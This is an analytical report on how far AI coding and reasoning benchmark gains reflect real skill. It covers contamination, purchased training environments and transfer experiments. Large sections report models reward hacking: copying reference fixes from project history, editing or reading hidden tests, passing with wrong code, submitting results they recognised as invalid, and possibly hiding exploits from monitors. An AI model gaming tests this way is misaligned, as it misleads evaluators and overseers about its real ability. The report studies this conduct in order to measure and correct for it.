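| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
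| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (further mathematics problems) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (health-care exam questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The gap stayed between −0.8% and 1.1% for both model sizes. It also stayed small when the team used only part of the training questions. The 7-billion-parameter model still reached 73.6% on MATH when trained on a tenth of the questions.

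When the same model learned by imitating worked solutions instead, the gap on MATH was about 35%. This comparison is imperfect because the model scored lower after imitation than it did at the start, even when it had trained on the test questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that test questions of this kind can no longer show whether a model has learned to generalise. A more favourable reading is that a pass/fail reward carries too little information for the model to memorise answers quickly, so both copies learned the same useful way of handling such questions. Either way, removing every test question from the training data would have lowered the scores by a point at most, whereas training on similar questions raised the HeadQA score by 23 points.

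The team then tested how far this learning extended by training each model in one group on a single level of difficulty. Their average scores were almost the same, but the models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones.

In the next test, two models were each trained on 2,000 closely related problems and then attempted problems that were less and less similar to them. The larger model's gain over its untrained version was 7.25 points on the closest problems, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, with a loss of 2.5 points on the most distant. The smaller model showed the same decline. Each group contained only 80 problems, so the final loss amounts to two problems and could be chance, but the steady decline is more convincing.

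The last test replaced a familiar rule with an invented one, such as a new order of operations in arithmetic. The larger model scored 74.8% on standard problems but only 41.2% on the altered ones, where it often applied the usual rule anyway. The experiment doesn't include the model's score before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether training caused this weakness.

The experiment used small models and short questions with one right answer, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for writing code. A software task can go wrong in many more ways, and a habit learned on one repository may help less on another. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat removing a benchmark from the training data as proof that the score measures general skill.

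### The market for practice tasks

Developers can make such practice tasks themselves or buy them. Barber and Denain found typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with complex software tasks occasionally reaching $20,000. Exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as a shared licence. They also cite a 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At typical prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, compared with 500 in SWE-bench Verified, though only part of the money would go to coding.

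Many purchased coding tasks have the same structure as a SWE-bench item. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that sellers spend large sums on companies' code repositories, which contain both the bugs and the engineers' fixes. A private repository gives a developer new tasks in the benchmark's format that don't overlap with it. Other purchases are closer to the benchmark. Barber and Denain found that the company Prime Intellect offered bounties for environments, including some based on well-known benchmarks. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) cites unnamed sources who claim that some buyers pay for questions specifically to climb leaderboards. It also reports that developers have begun testing what purchased data adds to a model, and have dropped suppliers whose data was poor.

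Revenue figures suggest a large market, but they include more than environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that the data company Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large AI models. Much of that isn't for environments, because Mercor also supplies human experts who evaluate answers. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes) notes that a widely repeated figure of $500 million a year in Chinese spending with American suppliers also covers data services in general. The share is clearer at Scale AI, which wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026).

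Much of this information comes from sellers, who want customers and investors to believe that demand is strong and that their tasks improve models. For example, the chief executive of Halluminate told Shao that four of the five leading American developers of closed models are paying customers. Prices that several people independently confirm, as in Barber and Denain's interviews, are more reliable than claims about how much a product helps.

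Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that improved environments already accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements should mostly continue the existing trend rather than speed it up. The author still expects easily verified skills to advance further than real-world usefulness. If both points are right, the recent trend already includes the effects of practice, and a forecaster can't use it as a baseline free of them.

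### What fresh tasks can and cannot remove

The usual remedy for contamination is to use tasks written after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. This works well against remembered fixes, but not perfectly. *BenchChecker* (2026) applied a statistical test for memorised repositories to 580 repositories created after the stated cutoffs of three older models. The test flagged 68 to 82 of them per model, because new projects often reuse old code and documentation. At the threshold used, a well-calibrated test would flag about 29 by chance, so the true number is probably nearer 40 or 50. Tasks also need replacing as new models are released with later cutoffs. Heiner puts the cost of writing one demanding task at $15,000, in an example where the benchmark's owners have to replace a third of the tasks every year.

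Contamination is only one possible reason for a sharp drop in score on fresh tasks. In the renaming experiment, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the fresh tasks, a difference of almost 30 points. Disguising the familiar repositories narrowed the difference by only 11 points. Much of the rest is probably because the fresh tasks are harder, so the whole difference is a poor estimate of contamination. It is safer to give an older and a newer model the same fresh tasks and compare the newer model's improvement over the older one there with its improvement on the old benchmark.

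Private test sets keep tasks off the internet, and both OpenAI and Heiner recommend them. But outsiders can't check them, and the two OpenAI audits show how much can be wrong even with tests that thousands of people have used. New or disguised repositories reduce the advantage of knowing a particular library, but the model still gets a clear bug report and is graded by hidden tests.

None of these remedies removes the gain from practice on the format. In the earlier example of a 12-point gain, perfectly fresh tasks with a sound grader would still show a gain of 9, including 4 points of narrow skill. Removing most of those 4 points requires changing the task itself. *SWE Atlas* had experts rewrite the problem statements to describe a goal and leave out many details, and it grades results with a detailed scoring guide. It also reports little similarity between successful refactoring patches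 and the reference solutions, which suggests that models weren't simply copying from memory.

A new format helps only until developers start training on it, which can happen quickly. Halluminate tests models on financial work, identifies where they fail, and builds training environments aimed at those failures. A model trained in them could then score higher on the test without having seen any of its tasks. A forecaster should give more weight to results from soon after a new format appears than to later ones, because by then developers have had time to buy or build practice material for it.

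## Removing passes earned by exploiting the grader

Contamination happens before a test begins, but a model can also find the answer during the test. The fix for a SWE-bench task is often on the public web or in the project's stored history. On the calendar task, a model with access to either could copy the patch a programmer wrote years ago. It could also tamper with the tests, as in the earlier example, or write code that returns the right date only for the inputs the tests use. Training can make such exploits common, and a raw score includes every pass earned this way.

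A model can exploit the grader by copying a correct fix it didn't work out, or by writing incorrect code that passes the tests. An audit for one exploit can miss the other, which is partly why published exploit rates range from under 1% to more than 70%.

### Passes the model didn't earn

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They call the share of passes that are unearned the integrity gap. An unearned pass is a violation only if there is evidence that the model found a way around the task, chose it knowingly, and used it to affect the grade. For example, if an agent puts its tests in a new file when the task required an existing one, and the grader doesn't notice, the pass is unearned but not a violation.

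The team at Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. A program scanned each attempt for signs of an exploit, a language model gave a verdict, and a second model tried to overturn it. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand. The automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31 attempts where they agreed with each other, though these were presumably the clearer cases.

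SWE-bench Pro had by far the most violations. The team compared each developer's models on tasks they had all passed, with some adjustment for the newest models. Among Anthropic's models, the share of tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. No model exceeded 13% on any of the other four benchmarks. Most violations on SWE-bench Pro involved finding the reference solution in the project's history, so the rates depend heavily on what each test setup let the model access.

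### Wrong code that passes

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong code instead. A language model wrote patches meant to pass a task's tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference solution on the same inputs, and called the task hackable if the results differed.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8%, or 32.0% when the model couldn't see part of the reference solution. Some of the patches that differed from the reference may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue lowers the first two rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. Comparing patches with the reference also ruled out supposed exploits on three other tasks, where they were the correct fix.

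These rates measure how often wrong code passes when a model is trying to fool the tests. Wrong code is much less common in ordinary submissions. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). This is a lower bound because a patch counted as wrong only if it differed from the reference on a stated requirement and all three model reviews judged it wrong. TestJack audited different attempts on the same benchmark, used a different rule for confirming errors, and rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts. Neither method would catch a copied fix, because it behaves exactly like the reference.

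Weak tests also seem to add less to scores than the attack rates suggest. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But most of that difference disappeared when the hackable tasks were compared with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass. The hackable tasks may just be easier to pass by any means.

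### How readily models take a shortcut

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need to judge each pass by altering tests to contradict the task description. In the calendar example, the issue would specify the last day of February while a test would require 1 March. A model that follows the description must fail, so every pass involves cheating.

GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one changed value, the rate was only 2.9%. These rates are for models from 2025 in a setup that made cheating easy, because the models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten tries. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing. Letting GPT-5 stop and report a faulty task cut its rate on contradictory tests from 54% to 9%.

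Instructions can matter just as much. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Instructions had far less effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking, and a prompt that stressed validity lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The tasks used synthetic tables and three types of shortcut, so the rate can't be applied to real research. Still, this behaviour is a more direct concern for research skill than copying a bug fix, because a researcher has to reject a good-looking result when the method behind it is unsound.

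### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators score exploited runs can matter more than the difference between two generations of models. METR (2026) found this when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness, so it calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

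| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings (log₂ 24). That is about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months, or 32 months at Kwa and colleagues' seven-month doubling time.

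Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length. Three pass without cheating, two fail, and five involve cheating. The model's success rate is 3 in 10 if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 3 in 5 if the evaluator drops them, and 8 in 10 if they count as successes. The 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

Each rule assumes a value for r, the share of exploited runs that the model would have passed honestly. Counting the exploited runs as failures sets r to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Dropping them sets r to the model's pass rate on its other runs, which is 60% in the example.

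That assumption is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models in a hardened setting with no answer to find, and nearly all of them still tried to recover one, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui infers from their behaviour that they learned this in leaky training environments. If the pattern also holds for METR's tasks, dropping the cheating runs leaves an easier set of tasks and makes the estimated horizon too long. For Sol, dropping those runs also left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

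METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The low figure is therefore more plausible than the high one. But METR's judgement rests partly on the trend, so a forecaster can't use it as independent evidence that the trend continued. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

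### When cheating makes a score too high

It doesn't follow from the fact that models cheat that their scores overstate their skill. Under METR's standard rule, a model that cheats on a task it could have solved gets a score that is too low. A raw pass rate has the opposite problem, because it includes every exploited pass. If s is the raw score and e is the share of passes that came from exploits, the corrected score is

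s × (1 − e × (1 − r))

An audit of attempts can estimate e, but estimating r requires closing off the exploit and running the model again. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, did both for the coding-tool company Cursor. Jain first had a model audit 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, and it judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. When Jain removed the projects' history, restricted internet access and repeated the benchmark, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

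The exploited passes made up about 55 of the original 87 points. If Opus could have earned none of them honestly, its second score would have been about 32%. The score fell by only 14 points, so r is about 74%. This means the model could apparently have written a passing fix itself for roughly three in four of the fixes it copied.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Restricting the internet also removes documentation that a programmer could fairly use, so part of the drop may not come from blocking exploits. But the model may still have remembered some fixes from training. The estimate also comes from one model on one benchmark, and r is probably lower on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further than Opus, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons and prefers its own private benchmark, but the worst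 result it published in the study was for its own model.

Subtracting every exploited pass can therefore give absurd results, as Luo and colleagues' SWE-bench Pro counts show. Each model in this table had one attempt per task.

| Model | Tasks passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Passes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 52 of 70 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 of 70 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
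| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 of 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 of 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 104 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Sol's score in the last column is less than half of GPT-5.1 Codex's, but this is much more likely because Sol copied many fixes it could have written than because it is less than half as good. The last column is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability and the raw score is an upper bound, with the gap between them depending on how often the model cheated.

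### Whether the exploited share is growing

If e × (1 − r) stays constant, exploits create only a level gap. They create a growth gap only if the inflated part of the score increases from one model to the next. Jain found such an increase for Anthropic's Opus models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark with several programming languages. These are the scores at the highest effort setting.

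| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the restricted score by 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent improvement depended on access to the web and the projects' history. Extrapolating from the standard scores would have projected growth two and a half times as fast as in the restricted setup. OpenAI's models didn't show the same pattern. The gap between the standard and restricted scores was 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5.

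Removing passes earned by exploiting the grader can also turn an apparent decline into a gain. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the raw score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74% to 51%, but the number of passes left after the audit rose from 13 to 32, so honest work may have improved a great deal. Violations fell partly because the newer model failed some of the tasks. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had 24 violations and Fable 5.1 had 4, so most of the drop remains when the comparison is limited to these tasks.

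Luo and colleagues don't attribute this reversal to better training, because they took the test setups as they found them, and some may have blocked access that others allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute offers independent support for the idea that cheating doesn't have to rise with ability. It found some cheating by every leading model it tested on cybersecurity tasks, but concluded that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Newer models could also be hiding their exploits better. METR warned that if later models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

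Exploits can therefore explain a large part of the rise in some scores over some periods, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that they add a steady amount each year. The safest comparison uses the same restricted setup for the older and newer models. For time horizons, this means applying one scoring rule to every model in the trend. Even then, a rising rate of cheating would bend METR's standard trend downward, because more runs that a model could have passed would count as failures.

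### The same exploits in training

Models find these shortcuts during training as well. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of task at once. In both training and evaluation, the models recovered reference solutions left in the environment. In one early run, they did this in 12.33% of all attempts at building software features, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward, so training was reinforcing the exploit. The team then removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files.

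Restricting the final benchmark removes the copied passes, but the model has still spent part of its training learning to look for answers to copy. It may then waste effort searching for them on new research questions, which have no published solutions.

Wrong code also earns rewards, though less often in the public data Rajan examined. One set, SWE-smith, contains 5,016 attempts that its makers kept because they passed the tests and then used to train an open coding model. Rajan checked 873 patches that weren't identical to the reference. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the issue, and a model reviewer classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. The same method gave 5.4% for a second set, R2E-Gym, and a similar one gave 2.3% for a third, Open-SWE-Traces. Most of the wrong fixes were not obviously deliberate tricks. For example, one patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components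 it should have. No person checked these verdicts, and a second model's verdicts on SWE-smith would have put the rate nearer 10%.

It isn't clear how much such rewards reduce a model's skill. Rajan makes no claim about this, and cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new tasks. A few wrong rewards among many correct ones may do little harm, but the experiment can't show whether that holds when two fifths of a run's rewards involve copying.

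### How far screening helps

Developers reply that they look for exploits and fix them, and some have described how. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Scores on other benchmarks did not jump, so Poolside suspected an exploit, traced it to project history that contained the reference solutions, and closed the leak. Forecasters can likewise give little weight to a sudden gain on one benchmark until scores on similar benchmarks rise too.

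Some developers also disclose what they find. In its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." For at least one older model, Opus 4.6, outside testing gives no reason to think the developer's score was inflated. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 56.7% for the model, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic reported. This is consistent with the difference of under one point that Jain found for Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show whether scores were inflated for the later models that copied far more.

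Screening also misses some cheating. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for the cheating in their experiment, and these monitors caught 86 to 89% of it on short problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. The monitors date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better, but a low rate of detected cheating is still weaker evidence of honest work on long tasks than on short ones.

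Repairing the benchmark is more reliable, but one repair is rarely enough. Luo and colleagues blocked the route to a hidden test on one task and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked. One of seven new attempts still read the test, because a second copy remained elsewhere. They therefore require new runs after every repair, to look for other routes and to check that the task is still solvable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 original tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time, according to Rajan. Rajan's attacker tried 100 tasks from the new version and still found wrong patches that passed on 23.

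A developer's statement that it screened for exploits is thus less useful than restricted scores for both the new model and its predecessor. If only a raw score and an audit are available, a forecaster can still calculate a range for the corrected score. For example, if a model scores 80% and an audit finds that 30% of its passes came from exploits, the corrected score lies between 56% (r = 0) and 80% (r = 1). Setting r to 0.74, the value from Cursor's test, gives a corrected score of about 74%, but this estimate applies only if the tasks are as well within the model's reach as the ones in that test were.

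## Testing whether the trained skill carries over to other tasks

After a forecaster removes exploited passes, the remaining score gain still includes both general and narrow skill. Researchers can separate the two by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its scores on another kind before and after training. If the score rises, some of the skill has carried over, which is called transfer.

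The experiments below all use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Commercial developers train on a larger and more varied set of tasks, so these experiments help explain how such training works but can't show how much of a commercial model's latest gain carries over to other tasks.

### From coding tasks to other coding tasks

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, and found gains on all six benchmarks they tried. They used only reinforcement learning, with one pass through the 1,700 tasks described earlier. In 1,000 of these tasks the model changes a real repository, and in the other 700 it works at a command line to produce a specified result.

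| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in 11 repositories | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding features, with reference solutions that average 668 new lines | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
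| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Familiarity with the format probably doesn't explain all of the gains. The gain was smallest on SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format as the repository tasks, though the many broken tasks OpenAI found in that benchmark may have held the score down. Nothing in the training resembled SWE-Marathon's long builds. Four of the six benchmarks came out after Surge had collected its tasks, and two of the six used a harness the model hadn't trained in.

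The improvement is statistically significant when pooled over the five independent sets of tasks (p < 0.001), but the gains on SWE-Bench Pro (35 more tasks) and SWE-Marathon (four more) are not significant on their own.

Mehta and colleagues then compared attempts before and after training. The original model often failed narrowly. Among its 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, the median passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% broke nothing that the tests protected. On one task for the web framework FastAPI, which listed 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, so it passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the task. The trained model put the functions where the specification required and passed all 137.

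A model that becomes slightly more careful can gain a lot on such a benchmark, because a task counts only if the model meets every requirement. Suppose a task has 20 independent requirements and the model meets each one 95% of the time. It then passes 36% of such tasks (0.95²⁰). At 97%, it passes 54%. This gain is valuable, since a program that almost works may be of little use, but it doesn't mean the model can do harder kinds of work.

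Some of the changes look more like better judgement. In one task, the model had to solve equations numerically in two dimensions without a reference program to compare against. The original model treated the problem as one-dimensional and checked its program against data built on the same assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. The trained model picked an exact two-dimensional solution, worked backwards to the input that would produce it, and tested its program on that pair. The test exposed an instability before the model submitted its work. Like the earlier examples, this one comes from the tasks that only the trained model solved.

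The improvement didn't come from longer attempts. On DeepSWE, the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result, since it comes from one training run, Surge sells training tasks of this kind, and all six benchmarks test an agent on software or command-line work. Mehta and colleagues also didn't train a second copy of the model on cheaper tasks, so we can't tell whether having experts write the tasks made the difference.

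In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains extend to repositories the model hasn't trained on. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified. In the first stage, the model imitated recorded attempts, with more weight on the better ones. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct fixes and for writing tests that catch wrong fixes.

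| Issues | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 used in training | 33.9% | 37.4% | 45.7% |
| 180 others from the same repositories | 33.3% | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| 90 from other repositories | 28.9% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.3% | 15.7% | 20.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The total gain was between 11 and 12 points in each of the first three rows, so hardly any of it depended on practice with those particular repositories. However, the result for other repositories is based on few tasks, since reinforcement learning added only seven solved issues out of 90. The team had also studied all 500 issues while developing its method, so the held-out issues were not completely new to it.

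On SWE-bench Pro, most of the gain came from the imitation stage. During that stage, the share of attempts with a formatting error or an overfull context fell from 39% to 26%, so part of what the model learned was probably how to work in the harness. Its score on DeepSWE stayed at zero throughout. The much larger Kimi model gained 12 points on DeepSWE, which suggests that transfer helps mainly with tasks a model can already almost solve.

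### From the command line to mathematics, and from office work to code

Other experiments tested transfer to less similar tasks. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained several models by reinforcement learning on 13,565 command-line tasks that a language model had generated across nine fields. They then tested one of the models, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a terminal available, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, a gain of about 13 problems out of 60. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%.

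The striking rise in mathematics shows that the model became better at solving problems with a computer, but not necessarily that its mathematical reasoning improved. The original model scored 67.5% without a terminal, and having one helped it only slightly. After training, it had learned to use the terminal on geometry problems. This transfer is still useful because researchers also work with computers.

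Ivison and colleagues also measured how much of the gain depended on their own harness. On Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark related to the main one, the trained model gained 16 points in the harness used for training and between 8 and 14 points in three others. These figures may be slightly high because the team reported the checkpoint that scored highest on Terminal-Bench Lite, though that choice has less effect on the mathematics result.

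A second study from Surge AI tested transfer from office work to software engineering. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 held-out office tasks and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

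The second gain is a net increase of about 42 solved tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance.

The model's working habits changed in ways that fit the higher score. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It also reread less, and its patches added about a quarter as many lines as before. A data-analysis task from another benchmark required calculating how often a homepage click led to a store visit. The original model divided clicks by store visits and continued even after noting that the resulting rates above 100% were strange, while the trained model divided store visits by clicks.

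It isn't clear that reinforcement learning caused these changes. Before that stage, the model had imitated 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6, and Ritchie and colleagues don't report its SWE-Bench Pro score after imitation alone. It may have copied good habits from Kimi instead of discovering them through reward. They also didn't train a second copy on an equal amount of coding work, so the experiment can't show how much less effective this indirect training is than training on coding directly.

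### Experiments that found little transfer

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer within a single project and found almost none. They built three kinds of task from Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model had to write the body of a function from its description, complete a half-written function, or repair a function using an error report. They also included LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

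They then looked at seven public models that other teams had trained to do well on SWE-bench. These models scored 13 to 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the models they started from, but the results on the other tasks were very different.

| Task | Models that improved | Range of changes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a function from its description | 6 of 7 | −47.1 to +4.7 |
| Completing a function | 1 of 7 | −48.8 to +0.8 |
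| Repairing a function | 1 of 7 | −33.4 to +4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 of 7 | −8.5 to +2.1 |

Performance declined in 18 of the 28 comparisons. The largest losses came from models that sometimes stopped following instructions, but other models followed the required format and still did not improve.

Shibaev and colleagues describe all seven models as fine-tuned on recorded attempts to resolve issues, which would be imitation rather than reinforcement learning. But Mehta and colleagues report that one of them, DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark), used reinforcement learning alone. It was the only one of the seven with more gains than losses, though it gained an average of only 1.2 points across the four other kinds of task, compared with 19.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

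Shibaev and colleagues also trained six models of their own by imitation, each on one of the three Django tasks. Every model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on, but 13 of the 18 scores on other tasks fell. This is good evidence that imitation training on one narrow kind of task produces a specialized model, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on varied tasks.

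The test conditions also made transfer harder to detect. The models had to answer in one step, without tools, whereas training on SWE-bench had prepared them to search a repository, run code and correct themselves. A model that had become much better at noticing a failed test would have had no chance to use that skill. The results are therefore stronger evidence against claims of general coding ability than against claims that agents learn useful working habits.

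Skills trained with reinforcement learning do not always carry over to other tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 14 open models on 16 benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 3.6 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 1.5 points elsewhere. Outside the trained fields, eight models got worse and six improved, with changes ranging from −28 to +46 points.

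Since those models differed in many other ways, Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained three copies of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code, and one on other kinds of reasoning. The mathematics and code copies gained 3 to 4 points in their own fields and lost about 1 to 3 points outside them. Both losses were statistically significant.

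Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over when two fields require similar reasoning. Training on mathematics improved scores on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved scores on questions about law, medicine or finance. Results were uneven across the 14 public models. One trained only on code gained 4.6 points on code, 7.8 on mathematics and 3.9 on general questions. Another code-trained model gained 30 points on code and 39 on mathematics but lost 25 on general questions.

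The general benchmarks are an imperfect test of reasoning habits. A medical exam question depends partly on medical knowledge, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters contains little factual knowledge. Training on code can't supply the missing facts, so a lack of knowledge may explain some of the failure to transfer. But research also depends on knowledge of the field, which training on code would not supply either.

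### Why open-ended work needs its own reward

Most comparisons change both the training questions and the way answers are scored, which makes it hard to tell which of the two limits transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model, which scores the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

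| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

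Mathematics and coding scores hardly depended on the kind of training. A model trained on chat, with no correct answers to compare against, improved at mathematics almost as much as one trained on mathematics. Training on mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points, even though those prompts contained almost no programming. The conversation score depended more on the kind of training. It rose somewhat under every reward, but most when the prompts were open-ended and a reward model scored the whole response.

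One explanation is that the untrained model already had much of the mathematical and coding ability, and any sensible reward brought it out. Yin and colleagues found that most of those gains came within the first 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving with more chat prompts. They also suggest that the reward model had learned something about correctness from human preferences. The conversation result is easier to explain, because an answer check doesn't measure how well a response explains its answer.

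More training on checkable tasks did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, a model from an earlier project, had trained on 230,000 checkable prompts, 46 times as many, but scored only 30.3% on the conversation benchmark. The extra practice added almost nothing to the uncheckable skill, which is the pattern that would produce a growth gap.

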